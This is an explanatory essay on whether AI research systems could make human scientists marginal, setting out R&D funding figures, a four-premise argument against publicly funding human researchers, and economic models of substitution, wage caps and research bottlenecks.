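# Whether AI Would Make Human Scientists Marginal, and What That Would Mean for Public Funding of Science

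## The claim and the background to it

Governments pay for a large part of the world's basic science, through their own laboratories, grants to universities and contracts with companies. Until recently, people did nearly all the thinking in that work. AI systems can now carry out whole research projects in some fields, and some researchers expect human effort in science to become marginal, meaning that removing it would change the course of science very little. If machines come to do research better and more cheaply, taxpayers might ask why they should pay people to do it.

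Whether the public should fund human scientists is a narrower question than whether people should do science at all. Heidari and Mohseni (2026) address the wider question in *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*. They imagine an oracle that gives a correct answer to any request, such as for a vaccine or a proof, without explaining why the answer is correct, and they ask whether humans would still have a reason to do science. They think so, but one objection they consider is that the value of understanding may justify individuals in doing science without justifying funders in paying for slower science. A taxpayer could accept much of their case for human inquiry and still raise that objection, because people can do science without grants, as amateur astronomers do.

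### Who pays for science, and what the money buys

In official statistics, research and development (R&D) means creative and systematic work that adds to the stock of knowledge or finds new applications for it. Basic research, such as studying how bacteria defend themselves against viruses, seeks knowledge with no particular application in view. Applied research has a practical purpose, such as finding out whether the same bacterial defences can be used to correct a faulty human gene. Experimental development turns existing knowledge into a product, in this case a treatment that doctors can prescribe.

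Most US spending on R&D goes to development. NCSES, the US government's statistics agency for science, estimates in *U.S. R&D Totaled $937 Billion in 2023* that the country performed $993 billion of R&D in 2024, of which $668 billion was development, $180 billion applied research and $145 billion basic research. Businesses paid for 75% of the total and the federal government for 19%, according to the National Science Board's *The State of U.S. Science and Engineering 2026*. But the federal government was the largest funder of basic research, with 40% against 34% for business, and universities carried out almost half of that research. Economists usually explain the public share by saying that private firms supply too little of the knowledge they cannot charge for.

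The question of public funding matters most for universities, which spent about $118 billion on R&D in the 2024 fiscal year. According to NCSES, $64.7 billion of that came from the federal government. That federal money was roughly one-fifteenth of all American R&D spending. Most of the rest came from the universities' own funds. The Science Philanthropy Alliance's *Science Philanthropy Indicators Report 2026* (2026) puts philanthropy at 21% of the support for basic and applied research at universities and nonprofit institutes.

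The Office for National Statistics' *Gross domestic expenditure on research and development, UK* (2026) puts British R&D at £79.4 billion in 2024, or 2.71% of GDP. Universities performed 23% of it, about twice the American proportion, and businesses performed 70%. Businesses funded less R&D than they performed, contributing £45 billion, or 57% of the total, according to the Campaign for Science and Engineering's *Overall R&D investment increased in cash and real terms in 2024*. Government, overseas funders, universities and charities funded the rest.

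Much of the public money reaches university scientists through competitive grants. A researcher writes a proposal that sets out a question, a method and a budget, and other scientists in the field review it. A funding agency, such as the US National Institutes of Health or UK Research and Innovation, then chooses among the proposals and pays the winners' universities, usually over several years. The total available is a political decision. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research and Development (R&D) Funding* (2026), the US president's budget proposal for fiscal 2026 contained $181.4 billion for R&D, 6% less than the estimated level for the year before.

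What a grant buys is chiefly people's time. NCSES's *Imputed amounts for higher education R&D expenditures, by type of cost* breaks down what American universities spent on research in fiscal 2024:

| Type of cost | Billions of dollars | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Salaries, wages and benefits | 51.5 | 44% |
| Indirect costs | 26.2 | 22% |
| Other direct costs | 25.5 | 22% |
| Passed on to partner institutions | 10.5 | 9% |
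| Major equipment | 3.6 | 3% |
| Software purchases | 0.25 | 0.2% |

Indirect costs are what a university spends to make research possible. Examples from the Association of American Universities include the upkeep of laboratories, data processing and compliance with patient-safety rules. When indirect costs are excluded, the share of salaries rises to 56%. These figures cover all university research, whoever paid for it, and the budget of a single grant can look quite different. Salaries took 42% of the total in 2010, according to NCSES's *Higher education R&D expenditures at institutions in the standard form survey population*, and the share stayed steady over the next fourteen years despite better software and laboratory robots. Some of the people paid these salaries are students. The federal government was the main source of support for a quarter of full-time doctoral students in science,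 engineering and health in 2024, according to the National Science Board. A proposal to let machines do the research therefore concerns both the largest item in the budget and how the next researchers learn their trade.

### What an AI research system is

An AI research system is software built on AI models that carries out several steps of a research project with little human help. Some developers call theirs an "AI scientist". The steps of a project include finding a question, reading what others have published, forming a hypothesis, working out what it predicts, designing and running an experiment that could count against it, analysing the data, revising the hypothesis and writing up the result. A program that performs only one step, such as AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, is a research tool and not an AI research system.

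In *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, King (2026) traces the history of AI scientists back to Adam, a robot that he and his colleagues built to study yeast genes and described in 2009. Adam stored background biology and rival hypotheses in logical form. It chose the experiments that would best distinguish between the hypotheses, ran them with laboratory robotics, and used the results to revise the probability of each hypothesis. King calls it the first machine to discover new scientific knowledge on its own, though only in one narrow and highly structured area of biology.

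Later systems use large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text and can write and run computer code. They range much more widely than Adam, but many do no laboratory work. A 2024 system named The AI Scientist did machine-learning research entirely on a computer. It proposed an idea, wrote and ran the code, analysed the output, drafted a paper and put the draft through a simulated peer review. King would rather keep the name "AI scientist" for systems that also use results to revise their hypotheses or theories.

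King grades autonomy from 0 to 5. At level 0 the computer calculates what someone tells it to, and at level 1 it handles one bounded task. A level 2 system strings several tasks together but needs people to select among its proposals or approve them. At level 3 the system chooses and runs experiments by itself to answer a question that people have set. At level 4 it handles a whole research programme, working out the subsidiary questions after people set broad goals, resources and ethical limits. At level 5 it also identifies important problems for itself and invents new concepts and methods to attack them. The grades measure how much people intervene. King warns that they don't measure quality, since a level 5 system could produce trivial work and a level 3 system could make an important discovery. In August 2026 he judged that no system yet had the breadth, depth and open-ended autonomy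 of a first-rate human scientist. He judged that machines could already do the individual components of science, but that combining them was difficult.

### Where the claim comes from

The idea that better minds could overtake human scientists is older than these systems. The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang (2000) explored it in *Catching crumbs from the table*, a one-page story in *Nature* written as a scientific journal's editorial. The journal's fictional editors observe that nobody has sent them original research for 25 years. Gene therapy on embryos has produced "metahumans", who share their findings by "digital neural transfer", and the translations into human language puzzle even the most brilliant human readers. Some human scientists have left the field. Those who remain practise hermeneutics, or interpretation. They decipher metahuman papers, take metahuman devices apart to learn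 the physics behind them, and monitor metahuman research facilities from a distance.

Chiang's editors know that some people call this a waste of time, like Native Americans researching bronze smelting when European steel tools were available. They reply that humans and metahumans do not compete in an "economy of abundance", that interpretation adds to human knowledge just as original research did, and that humans may spot applications metahumans overlook, such as a therapy that would let ordinary people upgrade their minds gradually. Their reply relies heavily on abundance, because where nothing is scarce, nobody has to choose between a scientist's salary and a hospital bed, and the question of whether taxpayers should fund human science does not arise.

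Readers have since put AI in the place of the metahumans. Norelli (2024), in *Artificial Scientific Discovery*, does so but rejects the fear that human scientists will become marginal, arguing that science is the art of explaining nature to humans and cannot exist beyond human language. Physicists already do something close to the work on alien devices that Chiang describes. Krenn and Champion (2026), in *Daedalus*, report that Krenn's programs have designed experiments no human physicist could find. Laboratories have built many of them, but learning from the designs can be extremely hard, even though they must contain some new idea or trick.

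In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, the philosopher Paul Humphreys (2008) distinguished a "hybrid scenario", in which humans deal with science that machines carry out at least in part, from an "automated scenario", in which science is completely automated. The distinction mattered to him because human understanding is limited. In the hybrid scenario, models and simulations have to suit both the computer and its human users, while in the automated scenario they only have to suit the computer. Even the hybrid scenario raises what he called the anthropocentric predicament, the problem of how humans can understand and evaluate methods that go beyond their own abilities. Most simulations are too fast and complex for any person or group to follow. Humphreys called such a process "essentially epistemically opaque" to someone who, by nature, could never know every element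 of it that bears on whether to trust the result.

He found the automated scenario more interesting, but he confined his paper to the hybrid one, which he expected to last for the near term. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) recounts that in later work he identified machine learning as the most prominent case in which people cannot translate a computer's procedures back into the terms of a human science. His definition of the automated scenario concerns only who does the work. Brandon Boesch's retelling in the magazine *Aeon*, *More-than-human science*, adds that the machines reason and theorise so far beyond human capacity that science no longer needs people, and that they may pursue questions no human has a motive to ask.

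A motive for automating science came from economics. Many models of long-run growth rest on a simple identity:

growth rate = research productivity × effective number of researchers

If growth holds steady while the number of researchers doubles, research productivity must have halved. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, found this pattern across the industries, products and firms they studied. Their best-known example is Moore's Law, the regular doubling of the density of computer chips, which came to require more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Conversable Economist's *Is it getting harder for research to boost productivity* (2020) describes a similar pattern in the US economy as a whole, where the number of researchers has multiplied while productivity growth has fluctuated only slightly.

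Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) read the record differently. In *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, they found that American firms' patents per unit of R&D have been rising, and that the link between a firm's patenting and its productivity growth has stayed fairly steady. The growth that remains after accounting for patents has declined instead. If they are right, AI that produced more ideas would still help, but it would not fix whatever else has slowed growth. Patents are an imperfect count of ideas, so the question is far from settled. Experts also disagree. The OECD essay *AI and scientific productivity* cites a survey in which 15% of respondents thought research productivity had fallen over the past decade and more than half thought it had risen.

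The pessimistic reading does explain why automation appeals. If every advance takes more researchers than the last, and no country can keep adding researchers indefinitely, software that anyone can copy looks like a way to sustain progress. King goes further and calls AI the only feasible way to make science productive enough to deal with climate change, food insecurity and future pandemics.

### The argument in four premises

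To get from these ideas to the conclusion that public money should stop paying human researchers, one needs four premises.

1. AI will outperform people at research tasks. For this to hold, AI research systems would have to do the work better than good human researchers do, at a lower cost, and across the sciences rather than in a few favourable fields.
2. No task left to people will hold back the rest. Whatever people still did, whether approving a trial or handling a specimen, would have to be so slight or so quick that more researchers would not make science go noticeably faster.
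3. What matters in science is its results. The whole worth of research would have to lie in its findings and their uses, so that the world lost nothing if no person had taken part in a discovery or could explain it.
4. Governments fund science for those results. Public research budgets would have to serve no further purpose, such as training skilled people, that depends on having humans do the research.

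If all four are true, human effort adds almost nothing to the output of science, and that output is the only thing about science worth having and the only thing governments are trying to buy. Governments would then have no reason to pay people to do research. They might still have every reason to pay for research itself, because experiments, instruments and compute (the computing power that AI models run on) cost money. People could also still do science unpaid, much as they still play chess although computers beat the best human players.

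## What "marginal" means

When people predict that human effort in science will become marginal, they may mean that humans will produce a small share of scientific output, that science would lose little if one more researcher stopped work, or that a researcher's work will be worth less than the researcher costs. Each can be true while the other two are false, and a funder deciding whether to pay a salary needs to know which one the evidence supports.

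### Share, marginal product and cost

Italians earn a small share of the world's income, but you can't tell from that whether they are poor. The economist Philip Trammell compares workers to Italians in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026). He notes that in every standard model of automation and growth, sufficiently advanced automation pushes labour's share of income towards zero. If machines can do everything people can and outnumber them, the machines' owners will collect more income than workers do, just as non-Italians together earn more than Italians.

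But the human share of findings can shrink simply because the total has grown. Suppose scientists in some field make 100 findings a year without machines, and a decade later they make 120 while machines make 11,880. The human share has fallen from 100% to 1%, but people are producing more findings than before, and each may still be worth more than it cost. Albrecht (2026), in *You are not a horse*, complains that popular arguments about AI and jobs leave out the possibility that labour's share falls while demand for labour is still rising.

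Marginal product is the extra output gained by adding one more unit of an input. If ten thousand volunteers are sorting galaxies in telescope images without machines and one quits, the others finish perhaps a few minutes later, so the marginal product of a volunteer is tiny. But if all ten thousand quit, there would be no catalogue. In *We Won't be Missed*, the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo (2025) considers the loss of many people. He writes that today's economy would collapse if half of us stopped working, whereas in the economy he models "we would not be missed". Anyone who calls human science as a whole marginal needs to show that losing many scientists would matter little, because losing one could do little harm even if losing all of them would be disastrous.

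Horses are the usual example of workers that stopped being worth their upkeep. Bayesian Investor's *Book review* (2007) of Gregory Clark's *A Farewell to Alms* describes them as labourers who lost their jobs when the value of their work fell below the cost of their food. The United States had 27.3 million horses in 1920 and, by Albrecht's figures, only about 3 million farm horses and mules by 1960. Horses were as strong as ever, but, as Maxwell Tabarrok explains in *What about the horses*, engines made food and transport so cheap that a horse's work no longer covered its upkeep.

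A research team could end up in the same position. Suppose six people drill all the ice cores a field depends on. They produce all of the output, and the field would lose about a sixth of its cores if one of them left. If the flights, fuel and food cost more than the cores are worth, the team is still too expensive.

### Four ways to outperform a person

The premise that AI will outperform people at research is just as vague, because a machine can beat a person on speed, cost, quality or reach. The economics writer Noah Smith gives examples of all four in Noahpinion's *Superintelligence is already here, today*. In an example of speed, OpenAI's model GPT-5 proposed experiments for an automated laboratory run by the biotechnology company Ginkgo. A commentator whom Smith quotes estimates that a human researcher might test 20 to 30 combinations in a good month, while this system tested 6,000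 in each round. The project also cut the cost of producing a protein by 40%, but that saving was on the protein, not the research. A better example of cheap research is the economist Scott Cunningham's estimate that producing a manuscript now costs roughly $100 in editing services plus an AI subscription.

As an example of quality, Smith cites an AI reviewer that caught a serious flaw in a cryptography proof after human reviewers had passed it. Reach means solving problems that no human could solve at any price. In the 1970s mathematicians proved the four-colour theorem by having a computer check a very large number of cases. The theorem says that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ.

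A system can have one of these advantages without the others. If a machine does a day's work in a minute but uses $2,000 of compute, a person who charges less is the better choice unless the work is urgent. When a machine is only faster or cheaper, some number of human hours can still replace an hour of machine time, so a person's help saves machine time. There may be no such number when the advantage is reach, because adding people doesn't help with a calculation that no number of people could finish. People may still contribute in other ways. Before a computer could check those cases for the four-colour theorem, mathematicians had to work out that checking them would prove it. Smith thinks AI may stay far ahead of people in speed and memory but never get much better than them at judgement and intuition.

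### Comparative advantage

Even if machines beat people at every research task, people could still have useful work to do. Noahpinion's *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* uses a textbook example of an investor who types faster than his secretary. The investor hires the secretary anyway, because typing would take time away from deals. The secretary has a comparative advantage in typing, which means that he gives up less other work to do it than the investor would.

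The same reasoning applies to a laboratory that produces mathematical proofs and referee reports, the assessments journals use to decide what to publish. Suppose the reports are equally good whoever writes them.

| | Proofs per hour | Reports per hour | Proofs given up for each report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | 10 | 4 | 2.5 |
| Human | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Suppose the laboratory has ten compute-hours and four human hours, and must write eight reports for a journal. If the machines do everything, they spend two hours on the reports and eight on proofs, and produce 80 proofs. If the people also write proofs, the total is 84. If the people write four of the reports instead, the machines spend one hour on the other four and nine on proofs, and produce 90. Each report a person writes frees a quarter of a compute-hour, enough for 2.5 proofs. People are slower than the machines at both tasks, but four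 times slower at reports and ten times slower at proofs, so their time is better spent on reports.

The laboratory should pay no more for that help than it would cost to have a machine do the same work. If compute costs $2 an hour and a machine writes a report in a quarter of an hour, the report costs 50 cents. An hour of work by a person who writes one such report an hour is therefore worth 50 cents. For that hour to be worth $30, compute would have to cost $120 an hour, or the machine would have to take 15 hours to write a report.

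Comparative advantage guarantees a useful task, but not a living wage. *On comparative advantage and AGI* explains that the principle identifies who should do which task to maximise output, not what anyone gets paid. Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, guesses there is a one in three chance that human wages will fall below subsistence within 20 years, and a two in three chance within a century. He distinguishes wages from welfare, since people could live on dividends, state benefits or charity. David Ricardo, the economist associated with comparative advantage, had a similar worry about machines. Acemoglu and Johnson (2024) quote an 1821 letter in which he wrote that if machinery could do all the work that labour did, there would be "no demand for labor".

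Barnett's case rests on diminishing returns. In a competitive market the wage equals the marginal product of labour, which in a standard model is

wage = a × A × L^(a−1) × K^b

where L is the amount of labour, K is capital such as buildings and equipment, A is the level of technology, and a and b are fractions. If AI workers are perfect substitutes for people, adding them is the same as raising L. With a at 0.6 and everything else fixed, ten times as much labour cuts the wage by 60%. A crowd of AI scientists sharing a fixed number of laboratories would reduce what each additional scientist could add. Barnett expects capital and technology to grow too, and he thinks wages may well rise for years, but he expects scarce land and energy to win in the end.

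Tabarrok objects that AI workers would not be perfect substitutes for human ones, because the exchange rate between them would have to be the same for every task, and a machine worth a thousand programmers might be worth only two economists. More machines would then let each person produce more, for the same reason as in the referee example, although the price of what people make may fall faster than their output rises. Readers replied that software can be copied. One estimated that raising and training a human worker takes about 20 years and $300,000, while starting another AI worker takes about 20 minutes. If the machine is cheaper at every task, it hardly matters that the size of the saving varies.

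### Restrepo's cap on wages

Restrepo, who sits on the AI company Anthropic's economic advisory council, extends the reasoning behind the 50-cent hour to a whole economy. He assumes that developers eventually learn how to use a finite amount of compute to do every kind of valuable work, including physical work, since computers can control machines. He also assumes that the stock of compute grows without limit. Even under these assumptions, a machine may be able to do a task but need so much compute that it makes sense for a person to keep doing it.

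For any one task, the model adds human and machine work together:

work done = human hours + (compute used ÷ compute needed to replicate one human hour)

Once machines do part of a task, a person who does some of it is worth the compute saved:

value of a human hour = price of compute × compute needed to replicate that hour

At $2 per unit of compute, a referee report that would take a machine a quarter of a unit is worth 50 cents, and a proof that would take a tenth of a unit is worth 20 cents. People therefore earn the most by specialising in whichever of their tasks would take a machine the most compute, and the cost of that compute sets their wage.

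Suppose people tried to escape the cap by keeping some tasks to themselves, so that machines wrote only proofs and people wrote all the reports. As compute grew, the number of proofs would rise while the number of reports stayed the same. If science needed both, moving some machines to reports would soon become worthwhile, and the machines' cost would again limit what a human report could earn. Restrepo points out that Ricardo's two-country example required only one of the countries to specialise. A large enough country makes both goods and sets their relative price.

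Restrepo calls a task bottleneck work if output cannot keep growing unless the task also expands or becomes infinitely valuable, and he calls all other work supplementary. Machines eventually take part in all bottleneck work. Some supplementary work, such as crafts or hospitality, may stay wholly human because the compute has better uses. But the people who do it earn less than the cap, since employers would switch to machines if wages reached it. Restrepo gives advancing science as an example of bottleneck work, though he suspects that academic economics may turn out to be supplementary.

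In Restrepo's model of science, progress comes to depend on the sum of the compute devoted to research and the compute equivalent of the scientists. If the first is a thousand times the second, doubling the number of scientists raises the total research input by 0.1%. Older growth models tie progress to the size of the population, because research needs human brains. Restrepo's model replaces brains with compute, and it comes close to implying that human science as a whole will be marginal.

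In Restrepo's model, labour's share of income falls to almost nothing, yet total wages end up at least as high as they were before AI. The share falls because people would supply so little of the world's computing power. Restrepo cites estimates of 10^15 to 10^18 operations a second for a human brain, and up to 10^54 for the world's computers in the long run. Even ten billion brains at the top of that range would supply less than one part in 10^25 of the total. To show that wages hold up, Restrepo imagines a representative group of workers who leave and rebuild the old economy in a zone without AI, where they could earn their old wages. If the wider economy uses its resources efficiently, it must lose at least as much output when they leave as they produce in the zone, so it must pay them at least their old wages if they stay.

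That argument covers workers as a group. A specialist with a scarce skill earns a premium until machines can do all of the specialist's tasks, and then pay drops to the value of the compute needed to do the same work. The argument also assumes that compute and human skill are the only scarce resources. Restrepo acknowledges that the guarantee would fail if the zone had to compete with data centres for land and energy. This is largely why he and Barnett reach such different conclusions about wages.

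### Replies to the cap

Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), responding to Restrepo in *Discussion*, doubt that compute will grow as he assumes. Improvements in chips have slowed, and they note that many tasks cost far more to do with AI than with people. They cite a 2024 estimate that, for tasks computer vision could already perform, employing people would remain cost-effective for decades even if automation costs halved every year. The cost of AI research systems could follow a very different path. In any case, scarcity makes compute more expensive, which raises the cap but does not remove it.

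Smith goes further in Noahpinion and argues that no amount of compute would make comparative advantage irrelevant. As AI produces more, society becomes richer and spends more on AI's best uses, so diverting AI to lesser uses costs more. In Restrepo's basic model, this cost eventually stops rising because each extra unit of compute adds the same amount of output and the price of compute levels off. But when he adds science to the model, growing knowledge makes every unit of compute more productive, which raises the value of the human labor that replaces it. This gives Smith's optimism some support, provided that AI is limited by resources people don't also need. If data centres and people compete for the same energy, Smith warns, AI's owners could bid up the price of energy until people could not afford food.

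Another reply is that people sometimes value having a human do the work. Thompson and colleagues give the example of athletes, whose struggle is part of what spectators pay for. Restrepo responds by asking whether you would insist on a human therapist if an AI system matched the world's best, knew you perfectly and was always available. He thinks enough compute can make up for the missing human touch. There is some evidence against him. Albrecht reports experiments in which making an artwork exclusive raised its value by 44% if a person had made it and by 21% if AI had. Imas, in *What will be scarce?*, expects spending to move towards goods valued for their human involvement as AI makes everything else cheap. According to Albrecht, Trammell thinks that new varieties of AI-made goods will erode this preference, much as other soft drinks cut original Coca-Cola's market share from half to less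 than a fifth. The reply has limited force for science, because few patients would pay more for a vaccine designed by a person.

Legal responsibility may be a stronger reason to keep people. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, note that major publishers do not accept AI systems as authors, because software cannot take responsibility for a paper or bear legal liability. They suggest that the human scientist may become the principal who takes responsibility for what AI systems do. Where the law requires a person's signature, no amount of compute can replace it, so Restrepo's formula does not apply. But the law could change, and one person might sign for many studies.

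Supervision can also be worth paying for when no legal rule requires it. Albrecht's test is whether adding a person to an AI system increases the value of what it produces by enough to cover the person's wage. If a supervisor prevents a million-dollar mistake once in every thousand projects, supervision is worth an average of $1,000 a project. That can support a good wage even if the supervisor contributes nothing to the other 999.

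### Three hard cases

Suppose a scientist makes a discovery one day before a machine would have. Her contribution is marginal in the ordinary sense of the word, because it barely changes the course of science. But its value depends on whether the later steps also happen sooner. If the discovery is a treatment worth $3.65 billion a year to patients, and they receive it a day earlier, she has added $10 million. If the treatment has to wait for a trial that would have started on the same date anyway, she has added nothing.

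If only one person can collect a sample that a study needs, the whole study depends on her, even if collecting it takes ten minutes. Restrepo's assumption that compute can replicate all valuable work is false for this task. Clinical trials have a version of this problem because, as Tomašev and colleagues point out, they are impossible without human volunteers. Often, though, a task needs a human, but not a particular one. If a thousand people near the site can fill a bottle with pond water, the study would lose almost nothing if one of them refused. Human work would be essential to the study, but each person's marginal product, and probably the pay, would be small. The work would not necessarily require a scientist either.

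The hardest case to judge is a person who asks a question that a machine then answers. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, divide research into generating questions, generating ideas, designing tests and carrying them out. They model scientific productivity as the product of a team's performance at each stage, so if any stage drops to zero, the total does too. The whole discovery could therefore be credited to the person who asked the question or to the machine that tested the answer, but they can't both get full credit. Tomašev and colleagues warn that it may not be feasible to work out each contributor's exact marginal contribution.

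Imagining the questioner removed shows what she contributed only if we also say what the machine would have done without her. If it would have stood idle, science loses the whole discovery. If it would have worked on the same question a week later, science loses a week. If it would have worked on a different question almost as valuable, science loses only the difference in value between the two.

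## Bottlenecks in research

AI can be far better than people at most of a project's tasks, yet how long the project takes can still depend mostly on a task left to people. Suppose a project has ten one-month steps. AI makes nine of them 100 times faster, but the tenth still takes a month. The nine faster steps take a total of 0.09 months, so the project is about 9.2 times faster, taking 1.09 months instead of ten. Even if those nine steps took no time, the project would still take a month.

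The slow step used to take a tenth of the project's time and now takes 92% of it. If two people can do that step twice as fast as one, adding a second person would once have shortened the project from 10 months to 9.5. Now it would shorten the project from 1.09 months to 0.59, so the laboratory would finish projects almost twice as fast. But a second person makes no difference if the slow step is waiting for cells to grow, so a bottleneck makes human work valuable only when the slow step is work that people do.

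### How easily machines replace people

Few projects divide so neatly, because people and machines can often take over parts of each other's work. Economists describe how easily one input can replace another by the elasticity of substitution. It is the percentage by which the ratio of two inputs changes when their relative price changes by 1%. A standard formula for combining human input H and machine input M into output Y is

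Y = [0.5H^r + 0.5M^r]^(1/r)

where the elasticity of substitution equals 1/(1−r). At an elasticity near zero, people and machines are useful only in fixed proportions, like pilots and aeroplanes. When r equals 1 the elasticity is infinite and the two are perfect substitutes.

A team with one unit each of human and machine input produces one unit of output. At that point, extra human input adds output at a rate of 0.5 per unit, and people account for half the value of what the team produces. Machine input then rises to 100 while the people stay the same.

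| With 100 units of machine input | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 2 | Perfect substitutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output (1 before) | 1.98 | 30.25 | 50.5 |
| Human marginal product (0.5 before) | 1.96 | 2.75 | 0.5 |
| Human share of output value (50% before) | 99% | 9% | 1% |
| Extra output from doubling the people | 98% | 8% | 1% |
| Output lost if all the people leave | 100% | 17% | 1% |

The human share is the fraction of output that people would receive if each input earned its marginal product. It rises to 99% in one of the three cases and falls to 1% in another, but the human marginal product does not fall in any of them. At an elasticity of 2, a person adds more than five times as much as before, and the human share shrinks only because the machines' total contribution has grown faster.

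The last two rows bear more directly on the premise that no task left to people will hold back the rest. The premise is false at an elasticity of 0.5, since doubling the number of people nearly doubles the output, and true with perfect substitutes. At an elasticity of 2, it depends on what people cost. Speeding up science by 8% might be well worth the salaries, although the people would not be a bottleneck in the usual sense. The ten-step project is an example of the 0.5 case, because adding up the times of separate steps gives the same answer as the formula with that elasticity and weights of 0.1 and 0.9.

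The reassuring row about marginal product assumes that people and machines are the only inputs. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) uses a production function in which they also need physical capital, such as buildings and equipment. If capital earns a third of output and its quantity is fixed, adding machines lowers the human marginal product once the elasticity exceeds 3. With perfect substitutes, increasing machine input from 1 to 100 units cuts it by 73%. Barnett's worry about AI workers crowding a fixed number of laboratories is an example of this effect.

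A field may also need fewer human hours per finding while spending a larger share of its budget on people. In the model in *Execution and Evaluation* (2026), better AI reduces the human labour per unit of output at any elasticity, but reduces the human share of the cost only when the elasticity is above 1.

Nobody knows the elasticity for research precisely. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), models of AI-driven growth usually set it between 0.5 and 0.67, based on estimates of how capital and labour replace each other across the economy. Estimates specific to AI research range from no substitution to easy substitution. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) examined how AI companies divided their spending between research compute and staff from 2014 to 2024. If companies bought much more compute per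 researcher whenever researchers became more expensive relative to compute, the two would be good substitutes. But Whitfill and Wu assumed that AI did no thinking of its own before 2025, so their data concern compute that people used for experiments and are weak evidence about AI that designs the experiments.

### Weak links

Growth economists call a task that limits everything else a weak link. The usual example is the space shuttle Challenger, which was lost in 1986 because a rubber seal called an O-ring failed, no matter how well the other parts worked. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) quotes the Stanford economist Charles Jones on another example. A desktop computer now has roughly 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, but its owner is not 100 million times more productive.

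Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied this reasoning to AI in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019). They argued that growth may depend less on what an economy does well than on what is essential and hard to improve. They also found that growth could explode if AI automated every task in producing both goods and ideas. The paper therefore supports both those who expect bottlenecks to matter and those who expect them to disappear.

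Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, put numbers on the argument. In their model people and machines are perfect substitutes within any one task, as they are in Restrepo's, but the tasks themselves are hard to substitute for one another, with an elasticity of 0.3. A machine can therefore replace a person completely at one task and make the same person more valuable at the next. Suppose some tasks become infinitely productive while the rest stay as they were. Then

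new output ÷ old output = (1/(1−s))^(e/(1−e))

where s is the share of total costs that those tasks accounted for, and e is the elasticity between tasks. Software makes up about 2% of American GDP. Making it infinitely productive would raise GDP by about 2% at an elasticity of 0.5, and by less at 0.3. If a third of the economy consisted of thinking that AI could do with infinite productivity, GDP would rise by less than a fifth at an elasticity of 0.3.

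By the same formula, if the tasks that account for half the cost of research became free and instant, research output would double at an elasticity of 0.5 and rise by about 35% at 0.3. If those tasks accounted for 90% of the cost, output would be ten times as high at 0.5 but only 2.7 times as high at 0.3.

Jones and Tonetti take some of their evidence for a low elasticity from the history of computers. The share of American business income that goes to computers rose to about 4.3% during the dot-com boom of the late 1990s and has since dropped to 3.0%, although computing power has multiplied. If businesses could easily have substituted computing for other inputs, its share would have grown as it became cheaper. This evidence comes from past computers, which could not decide what to compute. Jones writes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) that a computer can invert a matrix very quickly,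 but a person must still choose the matrix and the hypothesis to test. Developers of AI research systems are trying to automate that choice.

Not all models of research have weak links in this sense. Agrawal and colleagues multiply together a team's performance at each stage of research, so a hundredfold improvement at one stage makes the whole process a hundred times more productive even if the other stages don't improve. In a weak-link model, if only idea generation improved, most of the extra ideas would wait for someone to test them.

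### A model in which human research labour halves

Mark Daley reaches a much bleaker result for people in Western University's *Research and the commodification of intelligence*. He supposes that AI's research capability doubles every sixteen months and that laboratories can rent it cheaply. If people and AI are substitutes, he writes, the human part of research shrinks exponentially, with

half-life = 16 months ÷ (elasticity − 1)

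The human share of spending halves every eight months if the elasticity of substitution between AI and human researchers is 3, every sixteen months if it is 2, and every thirty-two months if it is 1.5. The share does not decline if the elasticity is 1, and it grows if the elasticity is below 1.

People fare this badly at an elasticity of 2, even though their marginal product rises more than fivefold in the earlier table, because Daley lets laboratories choose how many people to employ. In the table, the number of people is fixed. Suppose a laboratory has a budget of $1 million and spends half of it on staff. At that elasticity, if salaries and the rental price of AI stayed the same, it would spend $333,000 on staff after sixteen months and $200,000 after thirty-two. People would still produce more than they used to, but the AI that a dollar buys would have improved faster.

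The abstract of *AI-Accelerated Research and University Labor*, the preprint behind the essay, describes a halving of the demand for people relative to the demand for AI, which need not halve the number of scientists. If funders responded to more productive laboratories by multiplying that $1 million budget by two and a half over the thirty-two months, the laboratory would still spend $500,000 on staff. Daley calls his scenario a thought experiment, not a forecast. He also assumes some minimum need for people, since rules require oversight and somebody has to handle specimens. He expects that minimum to be close to zero in bioinformatics or theoretical physics and somewhat higher in wet laboratories, where people work with cells and chemicals.

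In *AI and the Research Team*, Fourie models why staff numbers might rise before they fall. Cheaper work makes it worthwhile to run a larger laboratory, while automation reduces the number of people each unit of work requires. The first effect is stronger for a long time, so a team whose tasks can all be written down as explicit procedures keeps growing until AI covers nearly all of them, and then shrinks. If this is right, we can infer little from a laboratory's hiring today about whether it will need people once the last few tasks are automated.

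Both outcomes depend on what laboratories are trying to produce. Daley's laboratories maximise publications, citations and grant money. AI may be a very good substitute for people in producing papers but a much worse one in advancing a science.

### More papers, more waiting

The broadest evidence on where scientists now lose time comes from Google and MIT FutureTech, a research group on the economics of computing. Their September 2026 paper, *AI in Science: Early Insights* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues), combined a sample of about 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini models, an inventory of more than 2,600 specialised scientific models and a survey of over 600 scientists. Nearly half the scientists used AI every day. They reported saving almost seven hours a week on average and putting most of that time back into research.

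Saving seven hours in a 40-hour week would let a scientist do about a fifth more work if the extra hours were as useful as the others, but they may not be. The scientists reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses, a lot of time spent checking AI output, and a shift towards safer questions. Computational work had become faster, so the delays moved to physical experiments and validation. A weak-link model predicts this kind of backlog, in which ideas accumulate faster than anyone can test them.

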